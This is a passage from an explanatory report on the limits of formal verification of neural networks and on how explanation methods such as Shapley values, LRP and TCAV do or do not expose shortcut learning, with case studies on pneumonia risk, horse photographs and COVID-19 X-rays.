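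The percentages also depend on which problems each set's proposers chose. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the set of photographs and left out problems that a basic method could prove. Another set deliberately includes many problems that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds, although it had timed out on only 5 percent of the 60,000 problems in the pool they came from. The best tool solved 63 percent of this set.

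Developers can also train a network so that proofs about it become easier, but this can reduce its accuracy. One network classified 83.5 percent of ordinary test images correctly. For 66.0 percent, the verifier α,β-CROWN also proved that no change of up to 2/255 in each pixel value would alter the answer. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, classified only 57.2 percent correctly.

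Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, appear mostly as very small models. The set devoted to them uses image classifiers with at most 76,000 parameters and about 60 percent accuracy, because its proposers reduced the number of layers to make verification feasible.

### Properties of images

For ACAS Xu, "an intruder straight ahead" is a range of distances and angles, but no comparable range of pixel values describes "an image that contains a stop sign". Defining the set of all such images exactly would amount to building a perfect stop sign detector.

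Engineers therefore usually start from one photograph and prove that small changes to its pixels do not change the network's answer. The traffic-sign problems in the 2026 competition take this approach, using three photographs for each of three networks and five sizes of change, for a total of 45 problems. Even if a verifier proved all 45, the proofs would cover only small changes to those few photographs and would not guarantee correct answers for other signs on the road.

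Wang and colleagues verified a network with more than 10,000 ReLUs that steers a car from camera images. Their property allowed the steering angle to change by up to 30 degrees, which is generous. When each pixel value could change by at most 1, they proved the property for five of ten images and ran out of time on the rest. With a limit of 2, they proved it for one image, and with a limit of 8, they found counterexamples for all ten. Like the pixel attacks described earlier, most of these changes would not occur in a real camera.

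Some properties come closer to real conditions. Wang and colleagues also changed the brightness of every pixel by the same amount, and proved the property for all ten images for changes of up to 10. One competition set covers movements of a camera in a room, but only tiny ones, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. Another approach puts an image-generating network in front of the one under test, so engineers can state the property in terms of a few settings, such as the distance to a vehicle. The proof covers every image the generator produces within those settings, but real images may differ from all of them.

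Requirements about averages also can't be expressed as properties that must hold for every input in a range, because such properties don't account for how often each kind of input occurs. Paterson and colleagues' sign detector, for example, must find a stop sign in 95 percent of frames, and whether it does depends on how often each kind of frame occurs on real roads.

### What lies outside the model

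A proof about ACAS Xu applies to the numbers the network receives. Suppose an intruder is 1,600 feet ahead and approaching, but a faulty sensor reports 16,000 feet. The network may then advise "clear of conflict" without violating property 3. Engineers can widen the input range to allow for a known measurement error, but this makes the proof harder and doesn't help if the sensor misses the intruder.

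A correct advisory at one moment also does not prove that the aircraft will stay apart, because that depends on how they move afterwards and on later advisories, which may come from other networks in the array. Katz and colleagues left this wider question to future work. Verifiers can now answer some such questions for small systems. In one 2026 set of 12 problems, each problem combines a controller, a model of the system's motion and a safety condition into a single network. Three tools settled all 12, but the systems have only two to six state variables, and the proofs hold only if the model of motion is accurate.

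Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the installed version rounds. This matters when an output lies very close to the limit. Earlier verifier competitions allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, so one tool could prove a property, another could report a violation, and the organisers could count both as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it violates the property with no tolerance when the organisers run the network on a fixed version of the software. A borderline case could still give a different result on different hardware.

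## Using explanations to find design errors

A verifier can check only the properties that someone has specified, and nobody will specify that a model must ignore the hospital tag until they suspect that the model might use it. Explanation methods describe what a model's outputs depend on, either for one output (local) or for the model as a whole (global). An analyst who reads such a description may notice a dependence that nobody had thought to check for.

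### Models that people can read

Some models need no separate explanation because people can read the model itself. A generalized additive model gives each feature $x_j$, such as age or heart rate, its own curve $f_j$ and adds up the results:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability, for example that a patient will die, and the left-hand side is its log odds. Each curve fits on a graph, so a doctor can look up how much the model adds to the risk score at age 70. Each extra point on the score multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If the average risk is 10 percent, $\beta_0$ is about −2.2, and a patient whose terms add up to +1 has a risk of 23 percent. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) also includes a few terms for pairs of features, drawn as heat maps. Together, the graphs and heat maps show the complete model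 rather than an approximation of it.

### Dividing one output among the features

Attribution methods are for models that nobody can read this way. Suppose a network gives an X-ray a 0.9 probability of pneumonia. The image has a hospital tag and an opacity, a cloudy patch in the lung that is a real sign of the disease. Analysts edit the image to remove one or both and record the output each time:

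| | No opacity | Opacity |
|---|---|---|
| No tag | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Tag | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The amount each feature adds to the rise from 0.2 to 0.9 depends on the order in which the analysts add the features. The tag adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes after the opacity, so its share is the average, 0.4. The opacity adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its share is 0.3. The two shares add up to the full rise of 0.7.

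These averages are Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. For a set of features $F$, with $v(S)$ the output when only the features in $S$ are present, the share of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The exact calculation needs an output for every subset of features. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample.

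If the tag gets a larger share than the opacity, that is a good reason to suspect a shortcut, but it doesn't prove one. The shares apply to a single image, and tags may have no effect on the network's output for others. The shares also depend on how the analysts removed the tag. If they covered it with a black rectangle, the rectangle itself may have changed the output. The calculation also doesn't show whether a dependence is unsound. The tag might identify a ward whose patients really do have more pneumonia, and whether the component should use that fact depends on its intended use.

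Integrated gradients, a method for neural networks, uses slopes instead of subsets. Analysts choose a baseline image $x'$, such as a black one, fade it gradually into the real image $x$, and add up how sensitive the output is to each pixel along the way:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, let $t$ and $o$ run from 0 to 1 as the tag and the opacity fade in. One function that matches all four outputs is $f = 0.2 + 0.3t + 0.2o + 0.2to$. The slope for the tag is then $0.3 + 0.2\alpha$, which averages 0.4, and the opacity gets 0.3, the same as before. Changing the last term to $0.2to^2$ leaves the four outputs the same but changes the shares to 0.37 and 0.33. The shares therefore depend partly on how the network responds to half-faded tags, which don't appear in hospital images. They also depend on the baseline.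 With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets a share of zero, because $x_i - x_i'$ is zero. A variant called expected gradients reduces this problem by averaging over many baselines.

LIME hides random parts of the image, records the outputs and fits a simple linear formula to them, giving more weight to versions that are closer to the original. With equal weights, the four outputs above again give 0.4 for the tag and 0.3 for the opacity. Giving less weight to the image without either feature moves these values towards 0.5 and 0.4. Adebayo and colleagues cite a well-known 2016 case in which LIME revealed that a network recognised wolves by the snow behind them.

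Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output. At each layer, it divides a unit's score among the units that fed into it, roughly according to how much each contributed, until every pixel has a share. Analysts usually display the shares as a heatmap over the image.

### Concepts, training examples and counterfactuals

Explanations that highlight pixels are poorly suited to some questions, such as whether a network uses a hospital tag wherever it appears. Analysts can test this with TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). They collect images with and without tags, record the values inside one layer of the network, and find the direction that best separates the two groups. Then they take images of one class and check whether a small step in that direction raises the output for the class. If it does for 90 of 100 images, the TCAV score is 0.9. Dreyer, Berend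 and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* that TCAV does not examine any part of the model that the chosen concepts don't cover. It is therefore more useful for confirming suspected errors than for discovering new ones.

Another approach is to look for the training examples that most influenced an answer. Influence functions estimate, without retraining the model, how the loss on one test case would change if a particular training example had been given more weight. If a network mistook a tagged X-ray of a sixteen-year-old's hand for a small child's, the most influential examples might be mostly tagged X-rays of small children. The analyst would still have to start with a tagged test image and notice the tag.

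A counterfactual is an altered input that changes the model's decision. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes how comparing it with the original shows which features mattered to the decision. Suppose the pneumonia network counts any output above 0.45 as positive. Removing the tag lowers the output to 0.4, so the result becomes negative. Removing the opacity instead gives 0.5, so the result is still positive even though the lung is now clear. With real images, an unrestricted search for counterfactuals tends to return faint pixel patterns like those in adversarial attacks, so researchers often use generative networks to keep the altered images realistic.

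### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a US project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks did best, reaching an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate program, which learned written rules from the data, produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

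The researchers asked the project's doctors about this pattern. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma who caught pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and this treatment was good enough to bring their death rate below average. A hospital that used the model to send them home would remove the care that had lowered their death rate.

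The design error is in the label. The data recorded who died after the treatment they received, but the hospital needed to know who would die without being admitted. Held-out data has the same label, so learning the asthma rule would improve a model's score. The researchers could have fixed the asthma problem, but they did not use the neural networks on patients because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned.

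Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. About 11 percent of the patients had died. Their additive model had 56 terms, and the graph for asthma again showed it lowering the risk of death. They could repair the model by deleting the asthma term or by redrawing the graph so that asthma raised the risk. Deleting the term would leave asthma with no direct effect on the prediction, but the doctors did not believe asthma was irrelevant, and related features such as wheezing might carry some of the same pattern.

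Other graphs were suspicious too. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because those patients got earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate graph looked odd because 91 percent of patients had a recorded rate of zero and nobody had a rate between 40 and 120. Apparently someone had entered every normal heart rate as zero.

Several kinds of model, including logistic regression, learned the asthma pattern, so it was clearly in the data. The evidence for its cause is weaker. It rests on the doctors' knowledge, because none of the 46 features records intensive care, and it would be unethical to test the explanation by sending patients with asthma home. Whether the pattern is an error also depends on what the model is used for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the unrepaired model good for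 health insurers, who presumably want to predict what happens to patients under ordinary care.

### A source tag on photographs of horses

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. One was a neural network and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique. They scored nearly the same on horses: the network's average precision was 81.6 percent and the Fisher vector classifier's was 80.5 percent.

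LRP heatmaps showed that the network and the older classifier worked differently. The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's heatmap highlighted the bottom left corner, where a small line of text gave the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse images had such a tag. The collection had been in use for almost a decade without anyone reporting this. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioners' faces, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts.

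The researchers then cut the tag out of a horse photograph. The older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the older classifier reported a horse. These edits are much stronger evidence than the heatmaps because they changed only the tag. But they were made on selected images, so they don't show what share of horse photographs the older classifier would miss without a tag.

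Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis. The method computes a heatmap for every image in a class and groups similar heatmaps. An analyst then looks at a few from each group. For the older classifier, the horse images fell into four groups. One group's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, and another's highlighted the hurdles and other surroundings of a riding event. The other two groups' heatmaps highlighted the source tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones.

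The grouping also exposed an error in the neural network, which had seemed sound. The network accepted only square images, so the preprocessing code padded each photograph by repeating its edge pixels. In photographs of aeroplanes, this usually produced a plain blue band of sky, which the network had learned to use as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. They confirmed that the network relied on the padding by filling the space in other ways, which strongly affected its output.

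### Markers on COVID-19 X-rays

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee's networks for detecting COVID-19 lost half their performance on a second collection of X-rays. The networks followed the design of models that other groups had published in early 2020. According to *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, those groups had few images of the new disease, so they combined positive images from one source with negative images from another. As a result, any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee did the same, taking 112,120 negative images from the NIH and 408 positive ones from an online collection of figures in scientific papers and images from websites.

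The researchers used expected gradients to see which parts of an X-ray influenced the model's predictions. Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted the letters marking the patient's left or right side, arrows drawn on the image, the corners, or the diaphragm. The researchers also trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The networks made the lungs cloudier or clearer, which is medically sensible, but they often changed the side markers and borders too.

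To test the markers directly, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, none lowered the positive image's odds by more, and only four raised the negative image's odds by more. The researchers also moved a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where shoulders tend to appear in the positive collection, and this raised the odds by a factor of about 700.

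These factors come from single images, so they show that a marker can determine the model's answer but not how often it does. The evidence that shortcuts mattered across the whole test set is the drop in performance on the second collection. The researchers checked other explanations for this drop and found a similar one with simpler models and when they counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study (Allen School, University of Washington, 2021).

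Patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in both collections, so a network that relied on position would keep part of its score on the second. Testing on the second collection could therefore miss this reliance, but the heatmaps gave evidence of it by highlighting the shoulders.

Other researchers have looked for shortcuts in such data without explaining any COVID-19 model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that each respond to one property of an image, such as its sharpness, and checked whether that property alone could separate positive from negative cases. Sharpness and contrast could each do so in COVIDx, an open collection that computer scientists had assembled, but neither could in three collections that medical professionals had curated. This check covers only properties that someone thought to build a detector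 for, but it can find some that a heatmap would hardly show.

### A defect detector that relied on fine detail

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) describes a more recent case involving such a property, in models trained without labels. It was published in a journal in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*. One of the models inspects factory products such as bottles and pills. It compares each new image with images of defect-free products, and the larger the difference, the more likely it is to report a defect.

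An ordinary heatmap looked mostly reassuring because the highest scores fell on the actual defects. But part of the score came from the empty background, and the heatmap could not show why. The researchers then divided the score by level of detail as well as by pixel, and found that the background's share came mainly from high frequencies, the very fine variation between neighbouring pixels.

The researchers therefore predicted that the detector would get worse without the fine detail. To test this, they replaced the code that shrinks the images with a better method that smooths them first. The detector then missed 26 percent of defects, up from 4 percent, even though the images were of higher quality. A factory could easily make this change when installing the model, and a test on the original images would not reveal the problem.

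The same study examined PubMedCLIP, a general medical image model that developers can build other classifiers on. A COVID-19 classifier built on it averaged 88.6 percent accuracy over the two classes, but it wrongly reported the disease in 40 percent of the negative images from the online collection of COVID-19 cases. An extension of LRP that explains why a model treats two images as similar showed that PubMedCLIP matched positive X-rays by the text on them. Unlike a comparison of error rates by source, this analysis didn't require knowing which collection each image came from.

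### From an explanation to an experiment

These successes follow much the same procedure, but they don't show how often it works, because analysts who look at heatmaps and notice nothing seldom publish the result. Only controlled tests with planted faults can measure the procedure's success rate.

1. **Explain many cases, including correct ones.** On held-out data, a shortcut mostly produces right answers, so looking only at failures can miss it. A fifth of the horse photographs had the source tag, so 20 random ones would include at least one tag with 99 percent probability. If only one in 1,000 had it, that probability would be 2 percent, and the analysts would need about 3,000 photographs to reach 95 percent.
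2. **Group the explanations.** Groups bring out patterns that an analyst would miss in single heatmaps, as with the aeroplanes. Grouping by error rate alone is less informative. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that a slice with many failures may involve one shortcut, several, or simply images that lack the evidence the task needs.
3. **Ask a domain expert what each group has in common.** The expert has to judge whether that feature has a sound connection to the task. Some features are beyond any expert's eye. According to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025), networks can predict a patient's race from several kinds of medical image in which human experts see no sign of it.
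4. **State a hypothesis that could turn out false.** "The network looks at the corner" is too vague. "Pasting the tag onto untagged X-rays will move more than 10 percent of them into the pre-puberty class" gives the team something to measure.
5. **Change only the suspected feature and measure the effect.** The team should use new images and compare the result with a control, such as changing a random patch of the same size. It is best to add the feature to some images and remove it from others, and to count how many answers change.

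Sometimes it is easier to test a model by removing everything that should matter from its input. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites a study in which hiding the lungs did not affect the performance of some COVID-19 models. It also cites a classifier that identified Alzheimer's disease with almost 100 percent accuracy from only the silent parts of speech recordings. If a model still performs well in such a test, something is wrong, and explanations can then help to find out what.

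Changing a suspected feature may have no effect even if the network uses it. A network that has learned to use both the tag and the border of the image may need only one of them, so removing either one leaves the answer unchanged. Features can also have a stronger effect together than separately. Dreyer and colleagues found that a network trained on everyday photographs associated oxen with palm trees, carts and Indian people. When a generated image contained only one of these, the network's score for "ox" was nearly always lower than for real oxen. When an image contained all three but no ox, "ox" was among the network's top five answers more than half the time.

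The team needs to repeat the experiment after any repair. Dreyer and colleagues examined a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, and found that it relied on plasters, rulers and reddened skin. They had labelled its internal units automatically, by passing the image patches that activated each unit most to a second model trained on skin images and text. They then removed the 40 units, out of 512 in one layer, that responded to such features. This hardly helped, as adding a red tint to the images still lowered accuracy on non-melanoma cases by more than 20 percentage points. Retraining worked much better. They removed training images with these features and pasted artificial versions onto others at random, so that the features no longer predicted the diagnosis. The network had evidently stored the shortcut outside the labelled units too.

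### Should developers use readable models from the start?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should use models people can understand directly, rather than trying to explain opaque ones. She reasons that a separate explanation must be wrong for some inputs, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. A heatmap also shows which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. Rudin denies that interpretable models are generally less accurate, especially when the data consist of meaningful features such as age and blood pressure.

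Caruana and colleagues' results support the point about accuracy. They compared their models on the pneumonia data and on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. These are the AUCs:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
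| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The table doesn't include a neural network, but the 1990s networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data. The additive model with pairs beats logistic regression by 0.014, so choosing a model that people can read sacrifices very little accuracy here.

One reply to Rudin is that people may not read a readable model. The model for hospital readmission has 4,456 terms, and at a minute per graph, a doctor would need 74 hours to look at them all. Caruana and colleagues instead examined the six largest terms for each of three patients, which is a local explanation of a readable model. This approach could easily miss a dangerous term that affects few patients. People can also miss problems in small models. Researchers on the 1990s project spotted the asthma rule in their readable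 models, but did not recognise the similar problems with chest pain and chronic lung disease.

The other reply is that a model is readable only if its features mean something, and a single pixel means nothing by itself. DeGrave and colleagues tried logistic regression, which is readable in principle, on their X-rays, but they first had to use a neural network to turn each image into 1,024 numbers that nobody can interpret. The resulting model did no better on the second collection than the full networks did.

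For patient records with a few dozen features, Rudin's case for readable models is strong, and developers who prefer an unreadable model should have to show what advantage it offers. Analysing camera images and X-rays still requires neural networks, but a readable model can help there too. If developers train one to predict the diagnosis from the hospital, the machine and the date alone, a good score is a warning that the images may contain a shortcut.

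## How reliably explanations reveal errors nobody suspected

People have found errors involving the source tag on the horse photographs, the asthma rule and the side markers on COVID-19 X-rays, and new cases keep appearing. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) used grouped heatmaps to examine a shortcut caused by digitally removing the skull from brain scans. Such reports don't show how often explanations reveal unsuspected errors, because twenty of them could result from 25 attempts or from 2,000.

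With planted faults, researchers can count how often an explanation method, or a person using it, tells the faulty networks from the sound ones.

### Heatmaps that ignore the model

An explanation can reveal an error in a model only if the explanation depends on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether heatmaps do. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, to destroy what it had learned, and compared the heatmaps before and after. With some methods, such as guided backpropagation, the heatmaps barely changed. They mostly traced the outlines of objects in the photograph, so they would look just as convincing for a network that had learned nothing.

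A supplier can also design a model so that explanations hide a feature it relies on. LIME and most estimates of Shapley values rely on the model's outputs for altered inputs, many of which look unlike any real case. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited this by building a classifier that could detect the altered records. It judged real defendants' records by race alone and the altered ones by an irrelevant feature. The explanations often named the irrelevant feature instead of race.

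A supplier can also hide a dependence without tampering with the model. One input usually has several possible counterfactuals, and the supplier can report only the harmless ones. According to *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), this selection can be impossible to distinguish from ordinary variation, even when the supplier discloses a lot about its procedure. The paper proposes setting the rules in advance for how explanations are generated and reported.

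### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

Most developers are not trying to deceive anyone, so the more common question is whether an explanation produced in good faith would expose a fault like the hospital tag. Adebayo and colleagues tested this on their bone-age networks and repeated the work with knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds. Besides the tag, they planted two other signals, vertical stripes and a blurred background. Each signal appeared with a single class. They counted a network as sound only if adding any of the three signals moved fewer than 10 percent of images into any class, compared with more than 85 percent for a faulty one.

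They then compared heatmaps using an index of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. As a rule of thumb, they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The "ideal" heatmap in the table highlights only the planted signal. The gradient method uses the slope of the output for each pixel, and SmoothGrad averages that slope over noisy copies of the image. These are the results for the bone-age networks:

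| Heatmaps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged images: faulty network and ideal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Untagged images: faulty and sound networks | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tagged images: faulty and sound networks | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tagged images: sound network and ideal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
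| Blurred images: faulty network and ideal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

If analysts already suspect the tag and explain a tagged image, the heatmap mostly highlights the tag (first row). The same check fails for the blur (last row), which has no edges or letters to highlight.

The second row covers analysts who have no tagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not alert them. Their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because the similarity between the faulty and sound networks' heatmaps was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on their own scale, so the heatmaps did differ. But an analyst normally has only one network, with no sound version to compare it with. Two sound networks with different random seeds might also produce heatmaps that differ this much.

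Explanations can also cause false alarms. A sound network's heatmap for a tagged image was moderately similar to the ideal heatmap, although the network ignored the tag. On the dog photographs, the gradient heatmaps of sound networks were closer to the ideal (0.76) than those of faulty networks (0.71). An analyst who took a highlighted tag as proof of a shortcut would have rejected the sound networks too.

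TCAV, the method that tests a concept someone has named, was less prone to false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. The researchers also tested six parts of the hand that a radiologist would inspect, such as the wrist. The scores for these concepts did not differ detectably between faulty and sound networks, so a team that tested only medically relevant concepts would get no warning. Software can propose concepts by cutting images into segments, but this found the tag in only 25 percent of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

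Influence functions had a similar limitation, because someone had to choose a tagged test image first. For such an image, the most influential training images for a faulty network included more tagged ones. A common quality measure for this method is the share of top-ranked training images that belong to the test image's own class. Planting a fault raised that share, so on this measure the explanations looked better for the faulty networks than for the sound ones.

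### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely don't deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
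|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and the TCAV scores rejected the faulty model, with a median of 2. Heatmaps did not lead people to reject it even after a warning.

The explanations did lower the ratings that participants without a warning gave the faulty model. Their median rating was 3 with any of the explanations and 4 with none, a difference that the researchers mark as statistically significant. With heatmaps or TCAV, they also rated the faulty model a point lower than the sound one. With influential training images, they gave the sound model a 3 as well, which looks more like general caution than detection. A rating of 3 would not stop a deployment. Experienced assessors with several days and the freedom to run experiments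 might do better, but the study gives no evidence on that.

### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the similarity measures are hard to interpret. In a toy task with hearts and ovals, they replaced the heatmaps with pure noise. The noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known faults, compared with 1 for a perfect heatmap.

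Their alternative is to see whether a program can tell from an explanation if the network behind it is faulty. For each planted fault, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks to recognise simple shapes. They used explanations from 70 networks of each kind to train a classifier, then measured its accuracy on explanations from the other 60 networks. Guessing would give 50 percent. These are the ranges across three planted faults (a small square, a stripe and random noise):

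| Explanation | First set of shapes (dSprites) | Second set of shapes (3dshapes) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concept extraction | 71–74% | 57–72% |

On the second set, the heatmap classifier was at least 98 percent accurate even for images without the planted signal from classes unconnected with it. People see nothing unusual in those heatmaps. The explanations therefore contained information about the fault that Adebayo and colleagues' participants may have been unable to extract.

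This doesn't show that people can find unknown faults. Cardozo and colleagues tested no people, and their classifier learned from 70 networks with the same planted fault as the ones it later classified. Developers who don't suspect that a network relies on a hospital tag can't train 70 networks that do. The classifier may also have picked up other traces of training on altered images. Developers can still use the method to look for faults they already suspect, if they have the resources to train the extra networks.

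### Later tests of heatmaps

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested the idea behind the horse story, that a heatmap highlights a watermark because the model relies on it. They put a translucent watermark on photographs of cats and dogs. In one training set it appeared on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats, in another on half of each, and in a third on none. The AUC of networks trained on the first set fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, which shows that they relied on it.

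All five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance whenever the watermark was visible, whichever training set the networks had learned from. The watermark's presence in the test image explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in that area's importance, while whether it had been informative or evenly spread in training explained at most 3 percent. A simple edge-detection filter, which involves no network, produced similar maps. When the researchers reversed the coding of brightness, so that dark pixels had the high values, two of the methods gave the area less importance with the watermark than without it, although the networks were about as accurate as before.

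These results weaken the horse heatmap as evidence, because a line of text might also stand out in the heatmap of a classifier that doesn't rely on it. The discovery still holds, because Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed it by editing the tag in and out of photographs. Their two classifiers also produced different heatmaps for the same photograph, so the heatmaps clearly depended in part on the model. The watermark was a weaker shortcut than the bone-age tag, since one image in five broke the pattern. A stronger dependence might show up more clearly.

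*Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) reports that adding a spurious feature to the inputs reduced the agreement between attributions and the features' true importance, for every model and explanation method tested. Attributions may therefore be less accurate when the inputs contain a spurious feature, which is when developers most need them.

### Later tests of people

Even an accurate explanation is useful only if its reader recognises the problem. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) asked 59 people to rate a simulated AI system that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. With each decision, participants saw five other images that supposedly activated the system in the same way. If all five had the same background as the original, the system was apparently using the background, which was irrelevant. An introductory video had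 warned participants that too much similarity could mean the system would fail on new images.

Most participants (40) rated the system about the same whether the background varied or not, 14 preferred it when the background stayed the same, and only five preferred it when the background varied. The participants were volunteers from a university's participant pool, not railway experts. They also had to infer the dependence from repetition across images, which is harder than noticing a hospital tag.

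Other studies suggest that people often skim explanations or let them create false confidence:

- In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), 87 percent of the participants who saw an attention test hidden in the explanations failed it, though the researchers concede that they hid it too well.
- *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) added material such as accuracy statistics to explanations of a discriminatory model that predicted who would pass the bar exam. As the title states, such additions led to unjustified support for the model.
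- *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which drew on 1,150 participants, found that uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting a classifier's decisions than no explanation at all.

Most studies with doctors don't test whether explanations reveal unsuspected errors. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews such studies and rates only eight of them (15.7 percent) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 percent unaided, 87.7 percent with an AI system's prediction and 88.5 percent with both the prediction and a heatmap. The increase from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. Heatmaps could still help an assessor find a shortcut that an AI system relies on, even if they don't help surgeons read scans.

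### Inputs that nobody chose to explain

Even with better heatmaps and more careful readers, a local explanation can miss an error that doesn't affect the input somebody chose to explain. For example, two networks might give identical outputs except on images with a hospital tag. LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients use only a network's outputs or gradients for the chosen image and altered versions of it, so if none of these has a tag, both networks get the same explanation.

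Real faulty and sound networks also differ slightly on untagged images, which is how Cardozo and colleagues' classifier could beat guessing. An analyst without such a classifier has to come across the tag. Let $p$ be the share of images with a tag, and $q$ the probability that the analyst notices the problem when explaining one of them. The probability of finding the fault in $n$ randomly chosen images is

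$$1-(1-pq)^n \approx 1-e^{-npq}$$

An analyst needs to review explanations for about $3/(pq)$ images to have a 95 percent chance of noticing a tag at least once, where $p$ is the share of images with the tag and $q$ is the chance that the analyst notices it in a tagged image's explanation. If one image in 1,000 has the tag and the analyst notices one in four, that is 12,000 explanations, or 200 hours at a minute each.

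Choosing well which images to explain can save much of this work. A network learns a shortcut from its training data, so a signal that is rare in operation may be common in that data. In the bone-age data, every pre-puberty training image had the tag, so an analyst who explained a few training images from each class would have seen it at once. This doesn't help with errors caused by a gap in the training data, such as a lack of stop signs with a certain kind of sticker.

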